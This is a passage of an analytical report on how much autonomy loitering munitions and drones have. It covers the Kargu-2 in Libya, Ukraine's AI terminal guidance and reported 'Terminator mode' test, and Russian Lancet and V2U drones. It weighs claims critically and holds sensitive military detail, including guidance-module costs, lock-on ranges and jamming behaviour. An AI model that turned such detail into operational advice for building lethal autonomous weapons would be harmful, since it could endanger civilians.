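The figures in Bode and Watts's report and catalogue do not show steady growth in the area loitering munitions cover or the time they operate, although Bode and Watts also argue that both keep increasing. Such increases would reduce human control, because the longer a weapon searches and the farther it flies, the less its crew can know at launch about what it will find.

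| Weapon | First shown or in service | Main targets | Range | Endurance | Operator's role in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Developed in the 1980s and 1990s | Radars | 200 km | 9 hours | Sets the area and frequencies beforehand |
| Harop | 2009 | Radars and targets seen on video | 200 km | 9 hours | Selects the target and can abort |
| Switchblade 300 | 2011 | People | 10 km | 15 minutes | Confirms the target |
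| Orbiter 1K | 2015 | People and unarmoured vehicles | 100 km | 2.5 hours | Flies the weapon or watches its video |
| Chien Hsiang | 2017 | Radars | 1,000 km | 5 hours | Possibly none after launch |
| Kargu-2 | 2018 | People and light vehicles | 10 km | 30 minutes | Performs the strike, according to the maker since 2021 |

The smaller weapons have much shorter ranges and endurance than the Harpy, so the area in which a Kargu-2 could find a target is far smaller. A circle with a radius of 10 km covers about 314 square kilometres, while one with a radius of 200 km covers about 125,700, or 400 times as much.

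Some families of weapon have become more capable. The Harpy NG, which IAI showed in 2016, flies farther and longer than the original and detects more radar frequencies. Companies have also begun launching small loitering munitions from aircraft, which adds the aircraft's range to the weapon's own. An official at the US company Kratos, which launched a Switchblade from one of its drones, said this extended the weapon's useful range "by orders of magnitude". Bode and Watts have a stronger case when they compare loitering munitions with air defence systems, which usually stay near the site they protect.

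A large search area also matters less if a person inspects the target before the attack. The crew of a Harop may not know at launch what it will hit, but the operator should know before it dives. The crew of a Harpy remains uncertain until it explodes. How worrying a long range is therefore depends largely on whether the operator really checks the target before approving the attack.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

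The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM. It became famous because of one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, completed in March 2021 by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors sanctions on the country. The paragraph concerns fighting a year earlier between the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord and forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

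The panel wrote that armed drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". From May 2021, news outlets reported that a drone might have attacked people on its own for the first time.

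The paragraph does not establish that. Bode and Watts point out that the panel did not state whether a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone, although it mentioned significant casualties in the battle. The panel also did not state whether the Kargu-2 was in autonomous or manual mode. The word "or" leaves open whether the autonomous weapons or the ordinary armed drones hit the convoys.

Even the remark about data connectivity is ambiguous. In a 2018 promotional video, STM advertised that the Kargu could "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A weapon used this way, like a cruise missile, needs no data link but doesn't choose its target. The panel's word "find" suggests that the weapon could also locate a target itself, and the same video appeared to show the drone detecting a parked pick-up truck before hitting it. Neither the video nor the panel's paragraph shows which function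 anyone used in Libya.

STM denied that the Kargu-2 had carried out autonomous attacks there. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said in June 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". Around the same time, he said the company used autonomy mostly for navigation, but also to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart. Classifying objects in this way is one step away from selecting a target.

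The company also changed its advertising. Before the UN report, it called the weapon an autonomous attack drone and advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Afterwards, it dropped "autonomous" from the description and said that the operator performs the entire strike, but it still listed automatic target recognition.

Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its language and not the drone, probably because of the publicity. This is plausible, since the new wording appeared soon after the news reports. But the earlier brochures may have exaggerated the drone's autonomy. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist they quote, says that makers of loitering drones exaggerate their autonomy when the software often only corrects the flight towards a target that a person has identified. Either way, a researcher who coded the Kargu-2's autonomy from STM's material in 2018 and again in 2022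 would have recorded a fall that probably never happened.

Analysts disagreed about the Kargu-2's capabilities and were cautious about how it had been used. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, said Libya had "quite possibly" seen a "flying killer robot", but stressed how hard this would be to verify. Later accounts have been less careful. In a 2023 post on a Red Cross blog, Bode and Watts write that the UN report "argued" that forces had used the Kargu-2 to attack autonomously, without human supervision or intervention. That claim is stronger than the UN panel's paragraph and Bode and Watts's own longer study, which describes the mode of operation as unclear.

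### Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh is a better-documented example of loitering munitions being used against a widening range of targets. Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. According to Bode and Watts, it seems to have used loitering munitions first against Armenian radars and missile launchers, and later against artillery, armour, supply lines and soldiers in assembly areas. The range of targets widened within six weeks in much the same way as it had in the weapons' designs over three decades. But the change was in what commanders chose to attack, and it is not evidence that the weapons operated more autonomously.

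One reported tactic comes closer to autonomous targeting. Azerbaijan is said to have turned old An-2 biplanes into remotely piloted decoys and flown them towards Armenian air defences. When the defenders switched on their radars to track them, Harops picked up the signals and dived at the source. Joël Postma, who describes the tactic in *Atlantisch Perspectief*, does not say whether an operator approved each dive. If no operator did, Azerbaijan was using the Harop, which is sold with a human in the loop, much as its predecessor was designed to work.

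Bode and Watts's account of Ukraine runs only to early 2023 and identifies at least six types of loitering munition in use, including Russia's Lancet. It also quotes two statements by the Ukrainian officer Yaroslav Honchar that are hard to reconcile. In an October 2022 interview, he said that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". Elsewhere, he said of loitering munitions applying force without human assessment, "We have not crossed this line yet". The first statement may refer to reconnaissance or other missions without an attack. Even an officer's account of his own side's practice doesn't establish how autonomous its weapons are unless he specifies which task the machine performed.

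### Did weak control become normal without discussion?

Bode and Watts argue from these cases that decades of building and using such weapons have set precedents for what counts as "acceptable" human control, and that nobody has openly acknowledged or examined these precedents. The idea that military practice can create norms without a formal decision comes from their wider research.

Bode and Watts argue that many loitering munitions appear to have the technology to select and attack targets themselves, even if users do not rely on it. An operator still has to approve the attack, but may be close to the front, short of time and inclined to trust the software. Watching several weapons at once makes careful judgment even harder, and the maker of the Warmate claims that one person can control ten. Armed forces keep buying and using these weapons anyway, so they come to accept hurried or uninformed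 approval as sufficient. Bode and Watts write that this process "already appears to have reduced the quality of control".

They also concede that open sources cannot show this. The rules under which crews operate are not public, and they write that they "cannot claim to know" whether armed forces use the latent functions in practice. Their evidence on the effects of stress and overtrust comes from research into other systems, including their own earlier study of air defence. That research makes weak control likely in some attacks, but it does not measure control over any loitering munition.

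Whether human control has declined also depends on the starting point. An operator who sees the target and can abort has more control than one who launches a Harpy. That operator may also know more about who is at the point of impact than a mortar crew firing at a grid reference does. Bode and Watts cite the argument that loitering could help soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians better than mortars or rockets do. Control has fallen only relative to a person who finds, identifies and attacks a target without software, and the study does not measure how well such people performed.

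There is even some evidence of the opposite precedent, in favor of direct human control. Most makers say that a person must approve each attack, and Bode and Watts call direct human control "a widely accepted principle". Their first recommendation is that states affirm and strengthen this standard. STM apparently rewrote its brochures under pressure from it, which the company would have had little reason to do if everyone already accepted weak control. Human control may still be weak in practice, but the catalogue cannot show that either.

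Diplomats have cited the Harpy for years, and the Kargu-2 made headlines around the world, so it is also an exaggeration to say that nobody has discussed these weapons. Bode and Watts argue more narrowly, and more convincingly, in their blog post that when existing weapons come up in the debate on regulation, people often treat them as examples of "best practices" instead of asking what might be wrong with them.

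The best-supported precedent is that states buy weapons that may be able to attack without approval, publish little about their operators' training or rules, and expect outsiders to accept the phrase "human in the loop" as an answer to questions about human control. Details sometimes slip out by accident, as when a 2015 US Army award notice mentioned the delivery of more than 4,000 Switchblades. The notice gave the public an idea of the quantity but didn't disclose how long an operator looked at the screen before approving an attack.

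## Which tasks has Ukraine handed to its drones, and in what order?

The catalogue of loitering munitions compares different weapons, whereas Ukraine's FPV drones let outsiders follow broadly one kind of weapon in one army through almost five years of war. In that time, software has taken over the last part of many flights, much of the navigation on longer routes and some of the search for targets, though officially a person still picks every target.

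CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that Ukraine has no legal or policy definition of autonomy. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote the report in early 2025 from dozens of interviews. Ukrainians often call any uncrewed machine "autonomous", which makes reports about these drones easy to misread. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS calls this the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated the machines by remote control.

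The table below gives an approximate order. The dates come from the earliest evidence in public reports, so first use may have been earlier.

| Task that software performs | Earliest evidence | Reported spread | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (manual FPV flight) | 2022 | Nearly all FPV drones until at least the end of 2024 | Everything |
| Finding vehicles in video, away from the drone | 2022 | 12,000 detections a week | Checks them and decides what to do |
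| Steering to a marked target | 2024 | Rare in 2024, common on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range drones from 2026 | Finds and marks the target |
| Navigating without satellites | 2024 | Long-range and reconnaissance drones, total unknown | Plans the route, sometimes flies the last stretch |
| Recognising targets on board | By early 2025 | Several products, number in use unknown | Confirms the target |
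| Steering interceptors into other drones | 2025 | Few Ukrainian models in 2025, unknown since | Flies most of them by video |
| Selecting and attacking targets alone | Mid-2024, one reported test | Ten drones | Chooses the area |

The steps overlap, and developers didn't all take them in the same order. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, described a five-step plan to CSIS: terminal guidance, automatic bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Makers of long-range drones needed satellite-free navigation much earlier.

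### Steering to a marked target

In 2022 an FPV pilot performed every step of an attack, and most attacks failed. Pilots told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed about 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50%. Hills can block the radio signal, the video can lag by two or three seconds, and the target vehicle may be moving. Russian units also protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so pilots often lose control of the drone when they most need to steer precisely.

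Terminal guidance lets the pilot mark the target from outside the jammer's range. On the VGI-9, which manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used systems, the pilot can still make small corrections after marking it, as long as the link works.

If the link fails, the pilot can no longer steer the drone, and nobody can call off the attack. CSIS describes the drone at that point as proceeding "without a human in the loop", although a person has approved the attack. A Harop operator can still abort during the dive, but an FPV pilot whose link has failed can't even see whether a civilian has walked into view.

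The length of this uncontrolled stretch depends on how far away the software can lock on to a target. CSIS reports that the distance grew from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and one kilometre in about 36. The period in which nobody may be able to stop the attack has therefore more than tripled, although the pilot's role looks the same.

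Few drones had terminal guidance in 2024. A Reuters report from the end of October, carried by The Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, quoted a senior official as saying that dozens of Ukrainian AI systems were in use, but added that only a small proportion of the fleet had them. In November, *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* (Bondar, 2024) described military AI as experimental and mostly confined to supporting tasks. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones of all kinds that its industry built that year. The 10,000 figure counts drones purchased rather than drones flown.

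Price was not much of an obstacle to wider use. The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100 in early 2025, according to CSIS. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, an undated article whose references suggest autumn 2025, gives roughly $70. Such modules are usually smaller than a bar of soap and fit many existing drones, so an army can add them without buying new drones.

The software inside the module has also changed. Early terminal guidance tracked a patch of pixels, which the Kyiv Independent compares to the focus tracking on an ordinary camera. It could lose a lorry that drove into shadow. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the paper that the company's newer software recognises the target itself and can keep tracking it through shadows and treelines.

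This shows how autonomy can creep. The company added recognition to make the steering more reliable, and the pilot still marks the target as before. But software that recognises the lorry it is following has already classified the object, so showing the pilot a label or suggesting the next lorry as a target takes little extra work. In the invented example of four drone updates, labels came as a separate version, whereas here an improvement to steering already included much of the work needed to add them.

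### Navigation without satellites

Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, so some drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps and satellite images. Long-range attack drones depend on this most because, according to CSIS, they must cross a 60 km wide belt of electronic warfare along the border and follow routes with more than 1,000 waypoints.

The Lyutyi, which reportedly accounts for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, but in early 2025 the final approach was mainly manual. One operator told CSIS that he receives a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, prepared by people he doesn't know. An FPV drone divides the work in almost the opposite way, with the pilot doing the flying and then letting the software finish. Ranking the two weapons by autonomy would be hard and not very useful.

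The evidence for this step comes mainly from operators and companies, because Ukrainian officials refused to discuss the technology with CSIS. The US company Skydio, for instance, says it raised the altitude at which its reconnaissance drones can navigate without satellites from 30 to 300 metres and has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. These figures don't measure how often crews fly the drones without satellite navigation.

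Automating navigation lets a drone work where no operator can reach it. Navigation is not itself a critical function, but automating it becomes important once the same drone can also recognise targets.

### Software that finds targets

Ukraine first automated the search for targets at desks, not on drones. In 2022 volunteers who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team trained software to spot Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. When the front settled and Russian vehicles stopped moving freely along the roads, the team turned to drone video.

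The Ukrainian military detects 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week, or more than one a minute, according to the Ministry of Defence's undated announcement *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The figure presumably counts each detection separately, so a tank that three drones film may be counted three times. The software is a decision-support system, and people decide what to do with its findings. In early 2025, people also still did most of the classifying and logging, according to CSIS.

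Recognition on the drone itself came later. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that such software in Ukraine was limited to basic recognition and tracking. A kit from ZIR System could recognise infantry, lorries, tanks, minivans and "civilian automobiles" and lock on from one kilometre away. A person normally still confirmed the target.

CSIS also writes that the ZIR kit can operate without communication on missions to "locate and neutralize targets within a specified zone". This closely resembles version 4 of the invented drone, which attacks a class of vehicles inside an area the pilot drew. This claim about the kit's abilities probably comes from its maker, whose declared goal is full autonomy. CSIS's account of the kit reports no attack in this mode.

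By October 2026, a drone in regular service had recognition software. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose software recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. NPR's reporter watched a test in which the pilot selected an old car, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The software flies the last 500 metres.

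The demonstration is better evidence than a brochure because an outsider saw the pilot choose the target, but the manufacturer arranged the test, which used one car in an open field. Azhnyuk also told NPR that this kind of technology can allow a drone "to choose a target autonomously", but the company's head of testing said that people choose the targets for its drones.

### When did terminal guidance become common?

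Reports disagree about how common AI was on Ukraine's drones in 2025. In June, the Institute for the Study of War published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). By autumn, the Kyiv Independent was calling AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, beginning in 2025.

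Defence ministry figures suggest that most of the growth in use came later. According to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026), the ministry said in September 2026 that hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. If crews had already been using terminal guidance on most FPV flights in late 2025, a tenfold rise would have required nearly ten times as many drone hits overall, which seems unlikely. The Kyiv Independent may have exaggerated how common the modules were, or many drones may have had the function but their pilots seldom used it.

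The ministry's statistic is unusually relevant because it counts attacks in which crews used the function, whereas most figures count products or purchases. But it comes without a starting number or a total, so the tenfold rise could mean an increase from 100 hits to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000. It also does not show how fast the share of AI-guided hits grew. If all drone hits doubled over the same months, that share rose fivefold.

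Other official figures measure supply. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons*, published in August 2026, counts more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in use for attacks. More than 200 companies make AI-enabled drones, and the state's online marketplace for military units lists 46 AI products. The ministry wants computer vision and AI on every drone at the front. Because it has openly chosen this expansion, creep would be a change in what the modules do after the army buys them, rather than their spread.

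Longer-range drones followed in 2026. Axe reports that "middle-strike" drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front, began hitting Russian convoys with AI targeting in the spring. He says the software steers the drone to its target even when the operator loses contact. The article's picture shows one such drone, a Hornet made by Swift Beat, just before it strikes a van. It supports the claim that these drones reach moving traffic, but it can't show whether the operator or the software chose the van. Axe also doesn't say how many of the tens of thousands of middle-strike drones Ukraine builds each year have the software.

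One experiment suggests that terminal guidance could extend further while a person still marks the target. The Kyiv Independent describes a 2025 test in which a V-BAT, a US reconnaissance drone, photographed a car from every angle. A cheap attack drone called the D4 then used the pictures to find the car by itself. Rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without the operators touching the controls.

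Used in combat, this method could extend the reach of terminal guidance to 100 km or more. The drone would still attack an object that a person had chosen, but perhaps an hour earlier. A lorry that carried ammunition when the first drone photographed it could be carrying wounded soldiers when the second one arrived. The rule that a person marks each target would then provide much less control.

### What the September 2026 trial tested

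The defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, held a large trial of terminal guidance in 2026. InternetUA calls it the first such trial to use one scenario and fixed criteria. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot steering. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their drones for purchase.

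Open criteria make this better evidence than a company's own test. The result shows that the technology works against moving vehicles, but three attempts are too few to show how reliably. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a trial half the time, and one that hits 80% of the time would pass about 90% of the time. InternetUA's account doesn't mention jamming.

InternetUA writes that the drone had to "detect and capture" the vehicle, which could mean that the software found it or that the pilot marked it on the screen. If the software found it, the ministry was testing target detection as well as steering.

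The official wording on the human role is also unclear. In August the ministry said a person makes the final decision on choosing the target and striking it, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). In September, after the trial, the ministry said a person decides "on use". This may just be a shorter way of saying the same thing, but taken literally, it could also describe a person who launches a drone and lets the software pick the target.

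### Interceptors

Ukraine uses small drones to chase Russia's Shahed-type attack drones. Software has obvious advantages in this role because a Shahed is fast and may swerve, and the delay in a pilot's video makes it hard to hit. Even so, Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent in autumn 2025 that interceptors "still rely on FPV technology", meaning that a pilot flew them by video. Most Ukrainian models lacked the AI that Merops, an interceptor from a company of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, already had.

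In 2026, developers were preparing to change this. ForUA reports that more than 100 companies can train software on the state's combat data, which includes visual and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather. The Lupynis drone's software also recognises flying objects. These reports don't show how many interceptors now steer themselves or whether any choose their own targets.

If Ukraine lets drones select targets routinely, it may well start with drones that attack other drones. A Shahed is as clearly a military object as the radars that the Harpy attacks. The Fourth Law's plan includes sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. The software could still make a serious mistake, such as attacking a friendly drone, but that would be less likely to kill a civilian than misidentifying a car.

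### How much more often do the drones hit?

The best-known performance figures come from the CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80% and often cuts the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

The second claim is mostly the first one in different terms. If one drone in eight or nine hits, the success rate is 11 to 13%, and if the rate is 70 to 80%, a hit takes about 1.3 to 1.4 drones on average. CSIS also says the drones are "three to four times more likely to succeed", which fits only a starting rate near 20%. From 10%, they would be seven or eight times more likely to succeed.

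Azhnyuk described a similar gain to the Kyiv Independent, saying that one brigade using his products had raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%, though he called the results preliminary. He sells the modules, and that brigade may have better pilots or easier targets than the rest. War Room reports a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. All three sources put the final hit rate near 80%, but their starting rates differ so much that the gain could be anything from less than double to eightfold. War Room's higher starting rate matches what CSIS heard about skilled pilots, so experts may gain far less from the software than beginners.

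The hit rate also depends on which flights are counted. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes or loses its link before the pilot has marked a target. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 48 of those hit. The hit rate is 80% per marked target but only 48% per launch, and each hit takes about two drones. Neither CSIS nor the Kyiv Independent says which rate it means.

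A "hit" also doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS explains that pilots accept a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone may reach the tank but miss its weak spot. It is believable that the software raises hit rates, since several sources agree and steering after a lost link solves a real problem. The exact size of the increase is not credible, and no public dataset compares flights with and without the software under the same conditions.

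### The "Terminator mode" test

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported that Ukraine had gone much further two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) recounts the story in detail.

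According to Kokhanovskyy, Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with a "Terminator mode" switched on. The drones searched for targets and attacked them with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. The drones sent back no video, so Ukrainian forces later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

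If this account is accurate, software performed both critical functions against people, with the human out of the loop. The claim is more direct than the UN panel's about the Kargu-2 in Libya, because Kokhanovskyy names the mode and says no operator was involved.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from one man with a commercial interest in the technology, who gave his account two years after the event. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that he was present. The later flight could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but the area was heavily contested, so artillery or piloted drones might have caused the damage. Without video from the ten drones, outsiders cannot check what each one attacked or whether all the targets were military.

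Kokhanovskyy's boast that "we know everything will be dead" also fits his own numbers poorly. Ten drones accounted for about three known targets. Several may have struck the same truck, but others probably missed, crashed or found nothing.

Even the date of the test is slightly uncertain. Small Wars Journal places it around mid-2024, which agrees with "two years ago". Komersant's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, a Ukrainian article from 24 June 2026, places it during "the Ukrainian counteroffensive", which usually refers to the summer and autumn of 2023.

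The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal, and its official position is that it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. A single test would not strictly contradict this, since testing a weapon is different from fielding it. Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the press event described talks with defence companies about loosening Ukraine's ban on fully autonomous final attacks against people.

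One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. That would explain the lack of reports of further missions. But this mission took two years to become public, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that Ukraine stopped such missions.

Someone deliberately switched on a mode designed to remove the operator, so the test was not creep. Creep would occur if a mode like this later became the ordinary response to a lost link, which is how version 4 of the invented drone gained it.

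### Can drones now find and hit targets without an operator?

Engineers and analysts gave good reasons in 2025 to doubt that such a mode would spread. The Kyiv Independent points out that a drone needs autonomy most when it has no connection, so it can't use the large computers that run chatbots and has to rely on whatever computer a 10-inch drone can carry. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy and noted that Tesla had worked on self-driving for ten years without making a product that people could be sure of. CSIS found swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, only in small experiments.

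Bondar's objection, which she gave to the Kyiv Independent, is that although the software can tell a tank from a person, distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, "or even a soldier and a civilian, has not been solved". Much of Ukraine's training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, which makes the problem harder. She also suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about AI. Azhnyuk's own estimates give some support to this. In 2025 he spoke of multiplying Ukraine's FPV forces by 100, and in 2026 he told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective".

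A year later, in September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, published by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, still concluded that AI could not fully replace the operator.

By contrast, in October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, published *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Already without an operator"). In it, Martyshchenko and Kuzakov (2026) quote a soldier who says that you may not even see the target, while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and guides the drone with a little square.

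The soldier's remark is important because it comes from a user, not a seller. It supports the claim that software now finds targets before the pilot does, rather than only steering to targets a person has already spotted. It doesn't settle whether the drone attacks by itself, because a pilot who sees a square around a distant object and presses a button would describe the experience in much the same words as one who only watches.

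The sceptics' arguments also don't rule out such attacks. Bondar argues that software can't reliably tell who is a lawful target, but a drone can attack without making that distinction. By Kokhanovskyy's account, the ten drones of 2024 attacked whatever they found, and a commander who believes that no civilians remain in an area may consider that good enough. Azhnyuk said in 2025 that full autonomy was already feasible in single demonstrations but that "massive deployment" was nowhere in sight. The limits of small computers and cheap cameras make such attacks more dangerous for civilians and friendly troops, but this deters an army only if it cares about the errors.

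## What do wreckage and footage show about Russia's drones?

Much of the evidence about Ukraine's drones comes from the people who build and fly them, while outsiders studying Russia's drones rely more on wrecks that Ukraine recovers and attack videos posted online. Reports based on this material often merge three claims: that a drone carried a processor able to run recognition software, that the software works, and that the drone chose its own target in combat. The evidence is usually good for the first claim but rarely for the third.

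| Drone | Was the processor found? | Does the software work? | Did a drone choose its own target in combat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Yes, according to Ukraine in 2026 | It can hold a marked target, with at least one visible failure | No good evidence |
| V2U | Yes, from 2025 | Probably for navigation, uncertain for targeting | Plausible, but the best-known case has another explanation |
| Shahed-type | Yes, reported in 2025 | Uncertain | Ukrainian claims only |
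| Tyuvik | No, reports rest on Russian announcements | Developers' claims only | Not claimed, since operators pick the targets |
| Molniya | Yes, in several wrecks | Uncertain, and one drone hit a building | Software reportedly chose an object at a place that a person had chosen |

### Who examines the wrecks

Most of the findings come from Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, known as HUR or GUR, which publishes them on the War&Sanctions portal. The directorate wants tighter export controls, so it has a reason to emphasise Western parts. It also benefits if foreign governments see Russian drones as a danger to themselves. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert who has inspected many wrecks, works closely with the military, so he is not an independent check on it.

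Independent investigators usually have less access. Faragasso, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, identified Western parts in the Lancet from online images and information. In 2026, Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two wrecked Molniya drones. The reporters photographed a small computer inside each, and according to The Insider, Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that it was the company's Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robotics and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The photographs are good evidence that the drones carried the module, but the only account of what its software does comes from Ukrainian experts.

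### The Lancet gains a function and seems to lose it

The Lancet is a loitering munition made by ZALA, a company linked to the Kalashnikov arms group. Russia began using a version with machine vision in the second half of 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (ISW). Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes a video of an October 2023 attack on what was identified as a rocket launcher. The operator kept the launcher inside a square frame until a green border and the words "target acquired" appeared, and the crosshair then stayed on the launcher until the strike. A person had evidently found the target. The software may then have steered the drone, or it may only have marked the launcher on the screen while the operator steered.

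The lock-on function did not always work. ISW describes a video from late January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Two weeks later, the journalist David Hambling noticed that the lock message and the box around the target had disappeared from recent Lancet videos. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and recalled it. Three experts consulted for Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* thought this was probable, although one of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

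The evidence for a recall is therefore a missing graphic in about two weeks of published videos. Whoever released them might have hidden the graphic, or ZALA might have changed the display. A simple recall also seems less likely because SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (1 March 2024) notes that Lancet footage now showed vehicle names in place of the generic lock message. If software produced those names, the Lancet had started to classify objects within weeks of apparently losing its automatic steering. ZALA may have withdrawn one function and added another, or it may just have replaced one software version with the next. Yet a year later, Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* still described the feature as "apparently abandoned".

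By August 2025 ZALA was advertising automatic targeting again. The Russian site www1.ru (2025) reports the company's claim that targeting is now "fully automatic", meaning that the operator points to an object and the Lancet stays locked on to it. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study that runs to March 2026, includes a similar account from a Lancet operator. He says he can switch on a feature called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack, and it "takes over and does the job". Because this account comes from a user, it is better evidence than the advertisement. But ZALA has also publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering.

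In March 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding modules based on Nvidia's Jetson in the Lancet and its smaller relative, the Scalpel. According to Euromaidan Press' *GUR*, the directorate said that pilots still steer these drones in real time and that Russia is "trying to introduce elements of autonomous guidance". The directorate's account is more believable because a more alarming one would have served it better. A retired Ukrainian major, Oleksii Hetman, described more autonomy after Lancet debris fell in central Kyiv. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, he says that such drones fly without any control signal and search for an object that matches a stored picture. Hetman was explaining how such drones work in general and doesn't claim to have examined the debris. Even if he is right, the drone he describes doesn't pick its own target, because somebody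 chose the object in the picture.

If Russia did withdraw the lock in early 2024, autonomy in a fielded weapon can decrease as well as increase, in this case without any treaty or public pressure. Russia probably withdrew it because the software missed. CSIS puts the price of a Lancet at around $50,000, so a lock that jumps to debris is an expensive fault that crews notice at once. This gives civilians limited protection, because an army that removes software for missing tanks might not remove it for hitting civilians.

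The Lancet is also evidence against a steady drift. Its autonomy seems to have gone up, down and up again within two years, and one task may have moved to the software while another moved back to the pilot. Comparing only the October 2023 videos with ZALA's August 2025 claims would show almost no change, while comparing January with February 2024 would show a decline. The overall direction may still be upward, since the function came back, but two observations of a weapon like this are very weak evidence of a trend.

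### The V2U loses its modem

Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed the V2U, a propeller-driven loitering munition, at a public event in Kazan in September 2024. Its first known use in combat was in February 2025. In June 2025 the agency published a list of the V2U's parts, including a Jetson Orin, and said the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

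The parts support a more modest claim, that the V2U could navigate using camera images. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone carries a camera and a 128-gigabyte drive, which would suit the image-based navigation that some Ukrainian drones use. The processor could be there for that alone. Calibre Defence adds that the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers had trained the software well, but a list of components cannot establish whether they did.

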